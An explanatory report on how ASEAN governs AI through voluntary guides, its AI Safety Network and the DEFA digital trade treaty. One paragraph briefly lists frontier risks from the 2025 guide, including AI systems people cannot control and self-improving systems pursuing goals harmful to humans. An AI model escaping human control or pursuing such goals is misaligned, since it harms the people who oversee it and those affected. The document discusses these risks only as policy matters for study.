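# ASEAN's voluntary AI governance guides and regional digital diplomacy

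## How ASEAN makes policy on AI

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has eleven member states with a combined population of nearly 700 million. It governs artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through regional guides, plans and declarations that governments and companies may follow or ignore. The main exception is a digital trade treaty, which ministers signed in November 2026 and which will legally bind the member states.

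Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded ASEAN in Bangkok on 8 August 1967. Brunei joined in 1984, Viet Nam in 1995, Laos and Myanmar in 1997, and Cambodia in 1999 (ASEAN, 2026). Timor-Leste became the eleventh member at a summit in Malaysia in October 2025, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026). The members range from Singapore, one of the richest states in the world, to Myanmar and Timor-Leste, which the United Nations counts among the least developed countries.

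The ASEAN Charter, the bloc's constitution since 2008, makes consultation and consensus the basis of decisions. A text passes when no member objects, so a single government can hold it up. If the members cannot agree, the national leaders decide how to proceed. ASEAN has no legislature to pass a regional AI law and no regulator to enforce one. Its small secretariat in Jakarta supports meetings between governments but has no power over those governments. The leaders generally meet twice a year, and a different member chairs ASEAN each year. The chair cannot overrule other members, but it can choose which issues to promote. Malaysia was chair in 2025 and the Philippines in 2026. Singapore takes over for 2027, with "deeper integration, wider partnerships" as its theme, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026). Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, has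 said that the country will use its year to align approaches to AI governance across the region, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026).

ASEAN has written separate advisory guides for two kinds of AI. The first, from 2024, covers *traditional AI*, which classifies, predicts or recommends, as a bank's credit-scoring model does. The second, from 2025, covers *generative AI*, which produces text, images or other content, as ChatGPT does. Much of ASEAN's work on AI also involves *dialogue partners*, outside states or blocs that have a formal relationship with it, such as Japan, China and the European Union. Australia became the first dialogue partner in 1974 (Parliament of Australia, 2023).

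### From proposal to policy

A proposal on AI normally starts with one member state, which sponsors it and often does much of the work. The Working Group on AI Governance, a group of officials from the member states, turns it into a draft. The draft goes to the ASEAN Digital Senior Officials' Meeting (ADGSOM), where senior civil servants clear it for their ministers. The ministers adopt it at the annual ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN), and presidents and prime ministers endorse the few texts that are politically important enough. Every member has to agree, so by the time a text reaches the ministers, it usually no longer contains anything that a government could not accept.

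Singapore has done much of the drafting. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, led the work on the 2024 guide, which the digital ministers launched in Singapore on 2 February 2024. The guide recommended a regional working group. Senior officials and telecoms regulators set one up the next month at a retreat in Phnom Penh, and IMDA chairs it, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*. In January 2025 the ministers expanded the group's task to coordinating all of ASEAN's work on AI. That month the group also released its main product so far, the 2025 guide on generative AI, which was adapted from IMDA's own generative AI framework, according to *Singapore Concludes Fruitful Chairmanship of the ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI). Because all members must agree and few have the staff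 to draft, a state that brings a finished text has a good deal of influence over the result.

The working group's other tasks are to write standards and assessments for particular industries, carry out joint studies, train officials and represent ASEAN in outside discussions of AI. None of the tasks IMDA lists involves inspecting companies or reviewing members' laws. Technology companies have been involved in events around the group's meetings. The group held its fourth meeting in June 2025 alongside a Microsoft seminar, and its fifth, that September, alongside a course for policymakers that Google helped to run.

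Proposals can go through the stages in different orders. Malaysia sponsored the AI Safety Network, a voluntary body for cooperation on AI safety. Malaysia's digital ministry led a feasibility study and consulted the other members only after the digital ministers had endorsed the network as a project in January 2025, as MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* recounts. For the 2025 guide, the working group had done this preparation. The leaders declared the network in October 2025, and the work then returned to the officials, who had to put the network into operation.

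### Trade and defence on their own tracks

The digital ministers control only part of ASEAN's work on AI. Trade officials negotiated the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), and economic ministers signed the treaty in Manila in November 2026 (Silvestre, 2026, *Asean signs digital economy pact as PH pushes responsible AI adoption*). The digital ministers supported the negotiations. So the officials who know most about AI write the voluntary texts, while other ministries are responsible for the one binding instrument.

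The defence ministers also set their own policy on AI, adopting a joint statement on its use in the defence sector in Penang on 26 February 2025. They acknowledge that members' armed forces are already building AI into military applications (ASEAN, 2025). The risks they list include an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence and a lower threshold for conflict. They commit to promoting responsible use and state that accountability "can never be transferred to machines". They also promise to share knowledge and training to narrow the gap between better and worse equipped forces, and to bring AI into the work of their existing expert groups with outside partners.

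The sentence on accountability is firm, but little in the statement would let anyone test it. The ministers recognise a need for safeguards, including human judgement and control over the use of force, and leave each state to apply them under its own obligations in international law. They do not rule out any weapon, set any date or require states to report. They welcome the 2024 guide, but it covers only commercial and non-military uses, so ASEAN has no guide of comparable detail for military AI.

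### The Hanoi meeting and the new masterplan

Viet Nam's minister of science and technology, Nguyen Manh Hung, chaired the digital ministers' sixth meeting, held in Hanoi on 15 and 16 January 2026. ADGMIN's host rotates separately from the ASEAN chair, so Viet Nam hosted it in the Philippines' year as chair, and Brunei will host the next in January 2027, during Singapore's. In ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), the ministers describe AI as "a new form of essential infrastructure", comparable to the physical and digital networks that earlier plans set out to build. One of the declaration's ten points is solely about AI. It has the working group lead on harmonising policy and on safety, with support from the AI Safety Network, and proposes shared lessons on AI infrastructure, practical trials and sandboxes, in which regulators let companies test a product under supervision.

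Most of the business was more routine. According to ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2026), the ministers endorsed 17 projects for the year, after 82 in the previous five years. An existing project that gathered AI companies' views produced recommendations as "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks", and each state may choose what suits its priorities and level of technology. The ministers also reviewed yearly work plans with the dialogue partners, and most of the plans include AI.

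| Dialogue partner | What the 2026 digital work plan covers |
|---|---|
| China | Policy alignment, digital infrastructure, open source, digital security and trust |
| Japan | AI and digital policy, cybersecurity, infrastructure, coordination |
| South Korea | Projects to build a base for AI, train people and promote its use |
| India | Training, a conference of regulators, telecoms technology |
| United States | AI, cybersecurity, undersea cables, cloud computing, online scams, support for DEFA |
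| Russia | AI, e-government, the digital economy, regional integration |
| European Union | Governance of AI and of digital platforms, online scams, secure connectivity, standards, digital trade, Earth observation |

The plan with China has no heading on AI, but the ministers took note of a new China-ASEAN centre for innovation in the AI industry. They went further with Japan, adopting a separate joint statement on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The United States, China and Russia all got a plan at the same meeting. ASEAN would find it hard to do otherwise, because its members lean towards different powers and, under consensus, any member can block a choice between those powers.

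The ministers also launched the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2026–2030, which guides five years of projects towards eight "desired outcomes". JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, summarises the first as broadband and 5G for remote areas, digital identity systems, and stronger cloud services and data centres, all of which AI services need. AI appears in the title of the seventh, on "sustainable, green, and AI-driven" digital transformation. The Masterplan treats AI throughout as a means to growth, inclusion and resilience.

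In the Hanoi declaration, the ministers expect the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2030 to guide updates to national digital strategies. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, repeated the point afterwards in Twentytwo13's *Asean Digital Ministers' Meeting welcomes adoption of Asean Digital Masterplan 2030* (2026). But the foreword to ASEAN's *Digital Masterplan 2030* (2026) says the plan is not meant to impose obligations on members and offers "a flexible framework" that respects their different levels of readiness. BowerGroupAsia's *ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting 2026* (2026) describes the plan as a signal whose results will depend on national priorities and each state's institutional capacity. That reading fits the foreword better than the ministers' expectation does.

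### The parliamentary assembly

The ASEAN Inter-Parliamentary Assembly (AIPA), where delegations from the national parliaments meet once a year, is the closest thing ASEAN has to a parliament. It dates from 1977 and took its present name in 2007. AIPA (2025) noted that Timor-Leste's parliament, an observer since 2013, could not become a full member until the country joined ASEAN.

AIPA cannot make law. Its delegates adopt resolutions, and each parliament then decides whether to take anything up, so the resolutions use verbs like "urge", "call upon", "recommend" and "encourage". The delegates have asked for steadily more on AI.

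The ASEAN Inter-Parliamentary Assembly (AIPA) did not mention AI in 2023. Its closest text that year, *Promoting Innovation, Transfer, Application and Development of Science and Technology* (2023), which Viet Nam sponsored, has one line in favour of developing and operating technology responsibly, on the basis of human rights and national security. In October 2024, at the Philippines' initiative, AIPA adopted a resolution on AI, *Encouragement in Strengthening Collaboration among ASEAN Member States on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The preamble lists the expected gains (10% to 18% of regional GDP, or nearly a trillion US dollars, by 2030) and risks from fraud to job losses. AIPA's requests are thin by comparison and do not include a law. It asked member states to bring AI into the region's digital integration in line with the masterplan and to write national AI strategies, and it asked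 parliaments to "discuss and agree on encouragement" of closer collaboration.

AIPA's *Harnessing Digital Economy and Transformation through Inter-Parliamentary Cooperation* (September 2025), which Laos, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Cambodia sponsored, calls on parliaments to enact legislation for ethical, responsible and safe AI, consistent with the 2024 guide. It also asks them to align national law with DEFA once governments have adopted it, oversee regional digital cooperation and report progress to AIPA. Each of the eleven parliaments could make the voluntary guide binding in its country by writing it into law. But the paper names only the 2024 guide, which covers traditional AI, and not the generative AI guide published eight months earlier.

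The Philippine House of Representatives held AIPA's presidency in 2026, and in February its speaker, Faustino Dy, urged member parliaments to pursue laws on responsible AI, as Lalu (2026) reported. The General Assembly met in Manila that November and passed 36 resolutions. According to Radyo Pilipinas' Filipino-language report *AIPA, suportado ang panukalang pagtatatag ng ASEAN AI Center* (2026), the delegations' joint communiqué encouraged members to strengthen their laws so that AI is safe, fair and transparent, and backed training for workers and cooperation through the AI Safety Network. The delegations also supported a Philippine proposal for an ASEAN AI Center. Another resolution, from Viet Nam, promotes women's role in responsible AI governance, according to the state broadcaster VOV's *Đại Hội đồng AIPA-47 nhất trí thông qua 4 Nghị quyết* (2026).

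No national parliament is known to have passed an AI law because AIPA asked for one. Viet Nam's National Assembly passed one in December 2025, three months after the country co-sponsored the call for legislation, but the timing alone does not show that the call led to the law. The Philippines sponsored the first AI resolution, but its national AI framework came from a presidential executive order, as Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026) reported two days before the assembly opened. In his closing speech, Dy acknowledged that most of AIPA's resolutions had yet to become "national action", as Orcullo reported in *Dy Urges AIPA Members to Transform Resolutions into Laws for ASEAN Progress* (2026). Dy and Singapore's speaker, Seah Kian Peng, who took over the AIPA presidency, both asked for better monitoring.

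Not all the delegates think that AIPA should lead. Dy's deputy, Ferdinand Hernandez, told reporters that its AI resolutions would be "patterned on what transpires in ASEAN", with legislation to follow if needed (Orcullo, *Hernandez Urges ASEAN Collaboration to Tackle AI's Growing Threat*, 2026). On this view, parliaments would wait for governments, whose own AI texts are voluntary.

### What consensus does to a text

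Any ASEAN member can block a rule, so a rule has to be acceptable even to the member that wants it least. The easiest way to get every member to agree is to make commitments non-binding, which is why ASEAN's ministers adopt principles, menus of options and plans that each state may apply at its own pace. This has the advantage that governments with no AI law and few specialists can sign without promising what they cannot deliver, while those that want stricter rules at home can still write them.

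Voluntary guidance is also quick to produce. The working group released the 2025 guide ten months after the group was founded, while the European Union's binding AI Act took about three years from proposal to approval. ASEAN was no faster with the DEFA, which is also binding. Its governments planned to open negotiations by the end of 2023 and signed the agreement in November 2026.

The drawback of ASEAN's voluntary approach is weak enforcement. Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan (2026) point out in *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* that the adoption and enforcement of ASEAN's guidelines depend on each member state's discretion and capacity. A government may decline to act, but capacity is the harder problem, because even a state that fully accepts the advice may have no agency able to examine an AI system, and no regional body will do it instead.

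## The two voluntary AI guides

The 2024 guide gives organisations a method for managing the risks of traditional AI. The 2025 guide gives policymakers a list of steps ASEAN could take on generative AI. Companies and member states choose whether to apply either guide, and neither changes anyone's duties under national law. Both follow frameworks that Singapore had already published for its own companies.

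### What the 2024 guide contains

ASEAN's 2024 guide is mainly for developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them. It covers commercial AI and excludes military uses. It lists a few risks of generative AI but otherwise leaves the subject for later, though some of its examples, from Singapore's government, concern products built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Two shorter chapters recommend steps for governments, such as training workers, funding research and supporting start-ups.

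The guide has seven principles:

- **Transparency and explainability:** people should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to understand its decisions.
- **Fairness and equity:** AI should not make discrimination worse, and deployers should test for bias regularly.
- **Security and safety:** systems should withstand attacks, and people should be able to step in before a system causes harm.
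- **Human-centricity:** AI should benefit people and not manipulate them.
- **Privacy and data governance:** organisations should protect personal data and control who can see it.
- **Accountability and integrity:** people remain answerable for what an AI system decides.
- **Robustness and reliability:** systems should give consistent results and cope with errors and unexpected inputs.

Few companies would object to any of these, and the guide allows exceptions. A company that cannot explain a complex model may instead explain the effects of the model's decisions, or document that the model gives consistent results. Companies may also keep a fraud detector's workings secret so that criminals cannot get around it.

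The practical advice has four components: internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations management, and communication with stakeholders, such as customers and employees.

### What came from Singapore, and who else tried to shape the draft

The four components, including their names and order, come from Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide for companies that Singapore issued in 2019 and revised in 2020. Both documents rate a system by the probability and severity of the harm it could do and offer the same three levels of human involvement. ASEAN also adapted its risk assessment template from the self-assessment guide that accompanies Singapore's framework. The 2024 guide uses six organisations as examples, three of which are Singaporean, including two government bodies.

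Singapore's framework has two main principles: AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should be human-centric. ASEAN expanded these to seven, drawing on ethics guidelines from UNESCO and the European Union (EU). It also added the recommendations to governments and advice on respecting the region's different cultures.

The EU had wanted Asian governments to adopt binding rules, including a duty on technology companies to disclose AI-generated content and the use of copyrighted material. In 2023 the EU and its member states sent officials to at least ten Asian countries, including Singapore and the Philippines, to promote the approach of its planned AI Act, according to BusinessWorld's *EU’s AI lobbying blitz gets lukewarm response in Asian countries*.

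Companies had a more direct way to influence the guide. That October, Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* reported that a confidential draft had gone to technology companies, including Meta, IBM and Google, for feedback. An IBM executive welcomed how closely it matched a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk. Reuters did not report what changes the companies sought, so their influence is hard to judge. The draft already lacked the EU's category of unacceptable risk, which covers uses that the AI Act bans, and the final guide lacks it too. The EU's influence is visible in the principles but not in the rules. A European Commission spokesperson told Reuters that similar principles mattered more than full harmonisation, and by that measure the EU got part of what it wanted.

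### How a lender would use the 2024 guide

A hypothetical lender that wants a model to predict which loan applicants will repay would start with internal governance, by deciding who is responsible for the model. A large bank might set up an ethics board with lawyers, engineers and outside experts. ASEAN accepts that this may be too much for a small company, so a small lender could give the job to its existing credit-risk committee. Business managers would check that the model serves the lender's goals, while technical staff would handle data and errors. Loan officers would need training in what a score means and when it may be wrong.

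The lender then decides how much control people should have. It estimates how likely the model is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, taking into account the effect on people's livelihoods, the number of people affected and whether the harm is reversible. There are three options. With a *human in the loop*, a person makes each decision and treats the AI's output as advice. With a *human over the loop*, the system decides while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a *human out of the loop*, the system decides alone. The lender might choose differently for different loans:

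| Loan | Severity of a wrong decision | Probability of a wrong decision | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First business loan to a market trader | High: the trader may lose a livelihood | High: the model has seen few applicants with no credit history | In the loop: an officer decides |
| Personal loan to a salaried worker | Moderate: other lenders are available | Moderate: records are good but incomplete | Over the loop: an officer monitors and can intervene |
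| Small increase in an existing customer's limit | Low: the customer can ask again | Low: the lender has years of payment records | Out of the loop: the model decides |

The lender has to make most of the judgements itself. The guide sets no numerical thresholds, and although it names three risk levels, its grid has no place for medium risk. A system is high risk if either severity or probability is high, and minimal risk if both are low. Two lenders could therefore rate the same model differently and both say they had followed the guide. ASEAN also warns that human control can fail through *automation bias*, in which officers get so used to approving the system's output that they miss its occasional mistakes.

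Operations management covers the model's data, testing and upkeep. The lender would check that its data represents the people who will apply. It should avoid using gender or ethnicity to decide who gets a loan, but it can use them to test whether the model treats groups differently. It also has to look for *proxy bias*, where, for example, a postcode stands in for ethnicity. It would train and test the model on separate data, record where the data came from, and watch for a drop in accuracy as the economy changes. To explain a refusal, it could use an example from the guide and tell applicants that they would have been approved if their average debt had been 15% lower.

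Finally, the lender tells applicants that it uses AI and how the score affects the decision, and gives them a way to correct their data. If the lender refuses someone a loan that matters to them based on the model alone, the guide recommends offering a review by a person. If another company built the model, the lender can require that company by contract to supply information about the data and safeguards.

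The lender can record its answers in ASEAN's risk assessment template, but it does not have to send the form to anyone. A regulator would see it only if national law or the regulator's own rules required that.

### What the 2025 guide adds

ASEAN's 2025 guide supplements the 2024 guide, whose principles still apply, but it is written for a different audience. Its recommendations are for policymakers at the ASEAN level, and it expressly leaves out recommendations for national policymakers. It also describes good practice for companies, mostly as background to what governments could do together.

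It starts from six risks that the 2024 guide had already listed:

- convincing mistakes, and people's tendency to treat AI as human
- inaccurate answers and disinformation
- deepfakes, impersonation and fraud
- infringement of intellectual property
- leaks of private or confidential information
- biases that a model picks up from its training data

The guide then has nine policy areas. Their names and order match those of the framework for generative AI that Singapore published in 2024.

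| Policy area | What ASEAN could do |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Agree on how developers, cloud providers, deployers and users share responsibility |
| Data | Share good data in regional languages and move towards a common approach to personal data |
| Trusted development and deployment | Write safety guidelines and agree on what developers should disclose |
| Incident reporting | Agree on what counts as an AI incident and how to track and report it |
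| Testing and assurance | Develop regional benchmarks and a list of preferred testing tools |
| Security | Share information on threats, encourage the reporting of flaws and write security guidelines |
| Content provenance | Share ways of showing where content came from, such as digital watermarks |
| Safety and alignment research | Bring researchers and national safety institutes together to set priorities |
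| AI for public good | Collect examples of responsible use and educate the public |

Each set of proposals comes under the heading "Areas for ASEAN to explore", and none has a deadline or a budget. In several areas, the proposal is to write further guidelines. The advice to align them with international standards is useful, because companies that sell across borders would otherwise face another set of tests.

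One page of the guide covers *frontier risks*, which come from highly advanced AI, and *systemic risks*, which come from its widespread use. The frontier risks include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, systems that people cannot control, and systems that improve themselves and pursue goals harmful to humans. The systemic risks include job losses and rising energy use. ASEAN treats all of these as matters for "future consideration" and reports a broad consensus that current technology cannot escape human control. That assessment dates from January 2025, and AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own have since become common. The guide recommends research into safety and *alignment* (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) but proposes no limits on dangerous models.

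The four use cases are more practical:

- **Project Moonshot**, from Singapore, is a free toolkit for testing language models.
- **Accenture**, a consulting firm, has an internal programme that assesses the risks of its AI systems and trains its staff.
- **PhoGPT**, from the Vietnamese company VinAI, is a language model trained on 102 billion words of Vietnamese text.
- **ThaiLLM** is a Thai-language model, in which Thailand's government is investing about US$3 million.

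PhoGPT and ThaiLLM show how countries can build AI for their own languages, as Singapore does with SEA-LION, but they show little about how to govern it. ASEAN consulted Accenture's experts for the guide, presented the company's programme as an example and cited its estimate of generative AI's economic value.

### If the lender launched a chatbot

If the lender now adds a chatbot to answer questions about its loans, the 2024 guide already recommends telling customers that they are talking to a machine and giving them a way to complain. The 2025 guide covers risks that a credit score does not pose. The chatbot might invent an interest rate, reveal another customer's data or give poor answers in a language that was rare in its training data. Criminals might also use generative AI to impersonate the lender's staff.

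The lender could adopt several safeguards that the guide describes as good practice. Before launch, it could use *red teaming*, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. It could filter questions and answers, restrict the chatbot to discussing loans and have staff monitor it. It could also ask the model's supplier how the model was trained and tested. ASEAN compares this disclosure to the ingredient label on food, but accepts that suppliers may protect trade secrets.

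The guide would be less help if something went wrong. If the chatbot quoted a false interest rate to hundreds of customers, the lender would need to know whether this counted as an incident, whom to tell and how quickly. ASEAN recommends a common understanding of these matters and points to definitions from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but the guide sets no reporting rules. The lender would have to rely on its own procedures and any national law that applied.

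### The dispute over voluntary rules

A company that does not want to pay for safeguards can ignore voluntary guidance. In *From Paper to Practice*, a study for Singapore's ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, Fong (2024) warned that the 2024 guide could be ineffective because it is voluntary. But Fong judged a light-touch approach right for the region because its members differ so much in their capacity to regulate.

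Much of Fong's criticism is about cost. Small firms spend more on compliance per employee than large ones, and often have to hire consultants because they have no specialists of their own. Specialists are also scarce. An industry study put the Asia-Pacific shortage of cybersecurity workers at 2.7 million in 2023. So even willing companies may not be able to follow the guide, and large firms may pull further ahead. Fong suggested starting with the riskiest uses and helping small firms with tax breaks or grants. Fong's study also called for more attention to laws that give people redress after AI has harmed them. The guide focuses on prevention and does not provide such redress.

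The best argument for voluntary rules is the members' unequal capacity. Fong cites World Bank rankings of the rule of law for 2021, which run from 0 to 100. ASEAN's high-income members averaged 89, its upper-middle-income members 57.5, and Myanmar scored about 6. A single binding law might be enforced in Singapore but not in Myanmar. Binding rules are still possible, since ASEAN has accepted them for digital trade in DEFA and could give weaker states more time to comply.

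Defenders also say that the guides help make national rules compatible. A contributor to LawTech.Asia argues that governments can build on the two guides, and that these suit the region better than copies of EU, Chinese or American rules. Shared terms and risk assessments would help a company operating in several member states. But each government may adopt only the parts it likes, so the company could still face different rules in each country.

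### Who has taken up the guides

It is hard to tell how many companies use the guides, because neither guide requires companies to register or report. Business surveys often measure something else. ASEAN (2024) published a poll from an ASEAN economic event in June 2024 in which 85% of respondents had used AI in their organisations, but this figure does not show how well they governed it. Fong cites a 2023 survey by Cisco, a technology company, in which 71% of large organisations in Indonesia counted as moderately or fully prepared for AI, against 48% in Singapore. These ratings are based on business leaders' answers about their own companies, and they predate the 2024 guide.

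The companies featured in the guides show that the advice is workable, at least for organisations with enough money and staff. But they are not evidence of uptake either. Accenture, for example, started its programme in 2022, before either guide existed.

The evidence on governments is better. Fong surveyed their policies again in February 2026, in Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*. Brunei is the clearest success. It had no AI governance policy when the 2024 guide came out, but in 2025 it published its own voluntary guide, which cited ASEAN's as a key source.

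Viet Nam has gone much further, with an AI law of December 2025 that was due to take effect in stages over four years from March 2026. Like the EU's law, it sorts AI systems by risk, but it has fewer categories and focuses on a system's impact, while the EU's focuses on its use. According to Fulcrum, Viet Nam drew on the EU's risk-based approach and on the Japanese and South Korean emphasis on innovation. The 2024 guide also recommends matching safeguards to risk, but this idea is so common that the overlap doesn't show Viet Nam took it from ASEAN.

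Thailand also originally used the EU's AI Act as a template for its draft law, and officials then spent two years adapting the draft to local conditions. The revised draft would let each industry's regulators decide which uses are high risk. Officials were still revising it in February 2026, with no clear date for passage.

Indonesia consulted the public in August 2025 on a national AI roadmap and ethics guidelines, according to BSA, a software trade body. By February 2026, Indonesia expected to issue its framework soon as presidential regulations, and industry regulators would again play a large part. Malaysia's framework was still voluntary then. The Philippines already had an AI strategy before the 2024 guide came out, according to Fulcrum, and has since set its national framework through the executive order mentioned earlier.

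These national policies have much in common, but the guides may not be the reason, since most of the policies draw on the same international sources that ASEAN used, including principles from the OECD and UNESCO. The guides seem to matter most to governments that have no framework of their own and want a starting point, as Brunei did.

Some members are not yet ready to use the guides even in that way. In February 2026, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar were still working on national AI strategies, and Timor-Leste's digital plan did not mention AI. Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste also had no data protection law in force, according to Fulcrum. Much of the 2024 guide's privacy advice relies on such laws, so a lender in those countries could follow it and still have no legal standard to meet.

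## The AI Safety Network and the digital economy treaty

The AI Safety Network, which ASEAN's leaders declared in October 2025, is still mostly a plan, but it could take on some of the joint work that the 2025 guide proposed, such as developing common tests and tracking AI incidents. DEFA, signed a year later, is legally binding, but it covers AI as one of many subjects in digital trade and probably requires little of governments on AI.

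### Why Malaysia wanted a network

Malaysia made the network one of its Priority Economic Deliverables, the projects it meant to complete during its year as chair. Gobind Singh Deo, the digital minister, presented it as a way to turn ASEAN's shared principles into "concrete action", according to MyDIGITAL, the government agency that ran the preparatory study. Under the plan, Malaysia will also host the permanent secretariat, which gives it a role in AI policy beyond its year as chair. It had no comparable role before, because Singapore chairs the Working Group on AI Governance and supplied the models for both guides.

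In the declaration of 26 October 2025, published by ASEAN (2025), the member states reaffirm their interest in AI's potential "while mitigating its associated risks". The risks they have in mind include misinformation, fraud, harms that cross borders and the members' uneven technical capacity, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, lists these functions for the network:

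- sharing knowledge and good practice
- coordinating research and cooperation between disciplines
- helping to develop national and regional safeguards
- working with universities, companies, civil society and outside partners

The network is voluntary and non-binding, and the declaration expressly respects national sovereignty. It will support ADGSOM and the working group, whose own texts are mostly advisory. The leaders left its working arrangements and a "sustainable funding model" to ministers, and asked Malaysia to coordinate the next steps and bring the digital ministers a formal proposal. The declaration describes civil-society groups as partners, which gives them a reason to ask to take part but no vote or right to information.

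### A secretariat without a known budget

The network's launch has slipped. In August 2025 ASEAN expected the first rollout by early 2026, according to The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025). By December the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) gave no date more specific than 2026. The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* reported that the digital ministers endorsed the leaders' declaration at their Hanoi meeting in January 2026, and that Gobind announced the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur. His statement gave no budget or opening date.

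In July 2026, nine months after the declaration, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, told an AI conference in China that the network "will be formally established within this year" (ASEAN, *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance*, 2026). As of early December, there was no known launch, budget, staff, membership list or completed work. All member states can take part, but none has to contribute money or people.

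The change of chair may have slowed work on the network. Under the Philippines, ASEAN worked on a different AI declaration for its leaders, on helping small businesses grow with AI, and the Philippines also proposed its own ASEAN AI Center. Neither project rules out the network, but ASEAN has few AI specialists to share among them.

### Can it test models?

The network has no known means of testing an AI model. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025), an entry in a database of digital policies, lists the declaration under "design and testing standards". But helping governments agree on standards is different from running tests, and neither CADE nor MyDIGITAL includes testing in its description of the network's functions.

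The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023, differs from ASEAN's network mainly in technical capacity. Neither body can give orders to developers, so the institute relies on companies' cooperation and cannot block a release. But it employs its own researchers and engineers, and leading developers let it examine some of their models before release. Its staff test, for example, whether they can make the models help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If they find a dangerous flaw, they can tell the company and the government, whereas the ASEAN network would depend on someone else to find it.

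Singapore has had its own AI safety institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, since 2024. ASEAN could get models tested most quickly if that institute and similar teams did the work and the network shared their methods and results with the other members. This would be worth doing even if larger countries had already tested the same models. Safeguards that work in English can fail in languages that were rare in a model's training data, so a test in London may reveal little about how a chatbot behaves in Khmer.

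### Three years of talks on DEFA

ASEAN's trade officials began negotiating DEFA in September 2023 (Cepeda, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, 2026), with Thailand chairing the negotiating committee (BusinessToday, *ASEAN To Formalise Digital Economy Framework At November Summit*, 2026). On 24 October 2025, two days before the leaders declared the AI Safety Network, the governments announced that they had "substantially concluded" the talks. In trade diplomacy, this means the parties have settled most of the terms but still have some points to resolve.

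Negotiators took another seven months to settle the remaining points. In May 2026 the economic ministers met in Cebu and told them to resolve everything outstanding, according to Manila Bulletin's *ASEAN concludes negotiations for landmark digital economy pact* (2026). PortCalls' *ASEAN finalizes agreement to unlock $2T digital economy* (2026) reported that the negotiators finished in Manila on 29 May. Ministers signed the treaty there on 14 November.

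In March 2025 the EU-ASEAN Business Council (2025), which represents European multinationals, sent suggestions for the draft treaty that drew on international practice and existing agreements. The agreements included the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which Singapore, Chile and New Zealand signed in 2020, and the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade pact with strong rules on data. The two gave negotiators very different models, since DEPA relies heavily on cooperation while the CPTPP contains firm prohibitions.

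### Which parts of DEFA are duties

A binding treaty can contain commitments that are too weak to breach. A government that agrees to share good practice on AI can satisfy that commitment with almost any meeting, whereas if it agrees not to block a type of data transfer, another government can point to a breach. DEPA's article on AI is weak in this way because the parties agree only to try to promote frameworks for responsible AI, and no party has to adopt a particular rule.

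DEFA seems to take the same approach. Before the signing, JETRO (2026) judged that its provisions on AI and source code set up cooperation and the sharing of good practice but "lack binding obligations". Singapore's description of the signed treaty, as Cepeda reports it, does not suggest that the final text is stronger. It lists AI among the subjects with common rules but mentions no duty on AI, and none of the priority projects that Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, mentioned involve AI. JETRO's reading is therefore the best available guide, though only the signed wording can confirm it.

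| Subject | What DEFA involves | How firm it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Data flows | Common rules for moving data across borders | Rules with safeguards; members may open sectors at different times |
| Payments, business identities and trade documents | Systems that work across borders | Candidates for the first joint projects |
| Personal data and online consumers | Protection in every member state | A duty, by PortCalls' account |
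| Cybersecurity and online scams | Closer work between governments | Cooperation |
| AI | Cooperation and shared good practice | Cooperation, by JETRO's reading |
| Source code | Cooperation on its protection | Cooperation, by JETRO's reading |

The treaty also deals with competition policy and the movement of digital workers, according to Newswav's *Asean officials conclude digital pact negotiations*.

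A regulator may want to inspect an AI system's source code, the instructions that programmers write, before allowing the system on the market. Software companies fear that such inspections will expose their secrets. The CPTPP bars governments from making access to source code a condition of selling mass-market software. Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Viet Nam belong to that pact, so they already owe this duty to one another. If JETRO is right about DEFA, the other seven ASEAN members have taken on no such duty and can still ask to see the code.

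The data rules could affect AI more than the provisions that mention AI. Developers need data to train models, and companies that use AI often send customers' information to data centres abroad. Gan said arrangements on data flows would be subject to safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security.

How much the rules restrain governments will depend on who interprets these exceptions. In the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a trade pact that the ten countries then in ASEAN signed with five neighbours in 2020, each government decides which limits on data its security requires. RCEP's dispute settlement procedure also does not cover any of its electronic commerce chapter. Similar terms in DEFA would make its data rules very hard to enforce, even though they would be legally binding.

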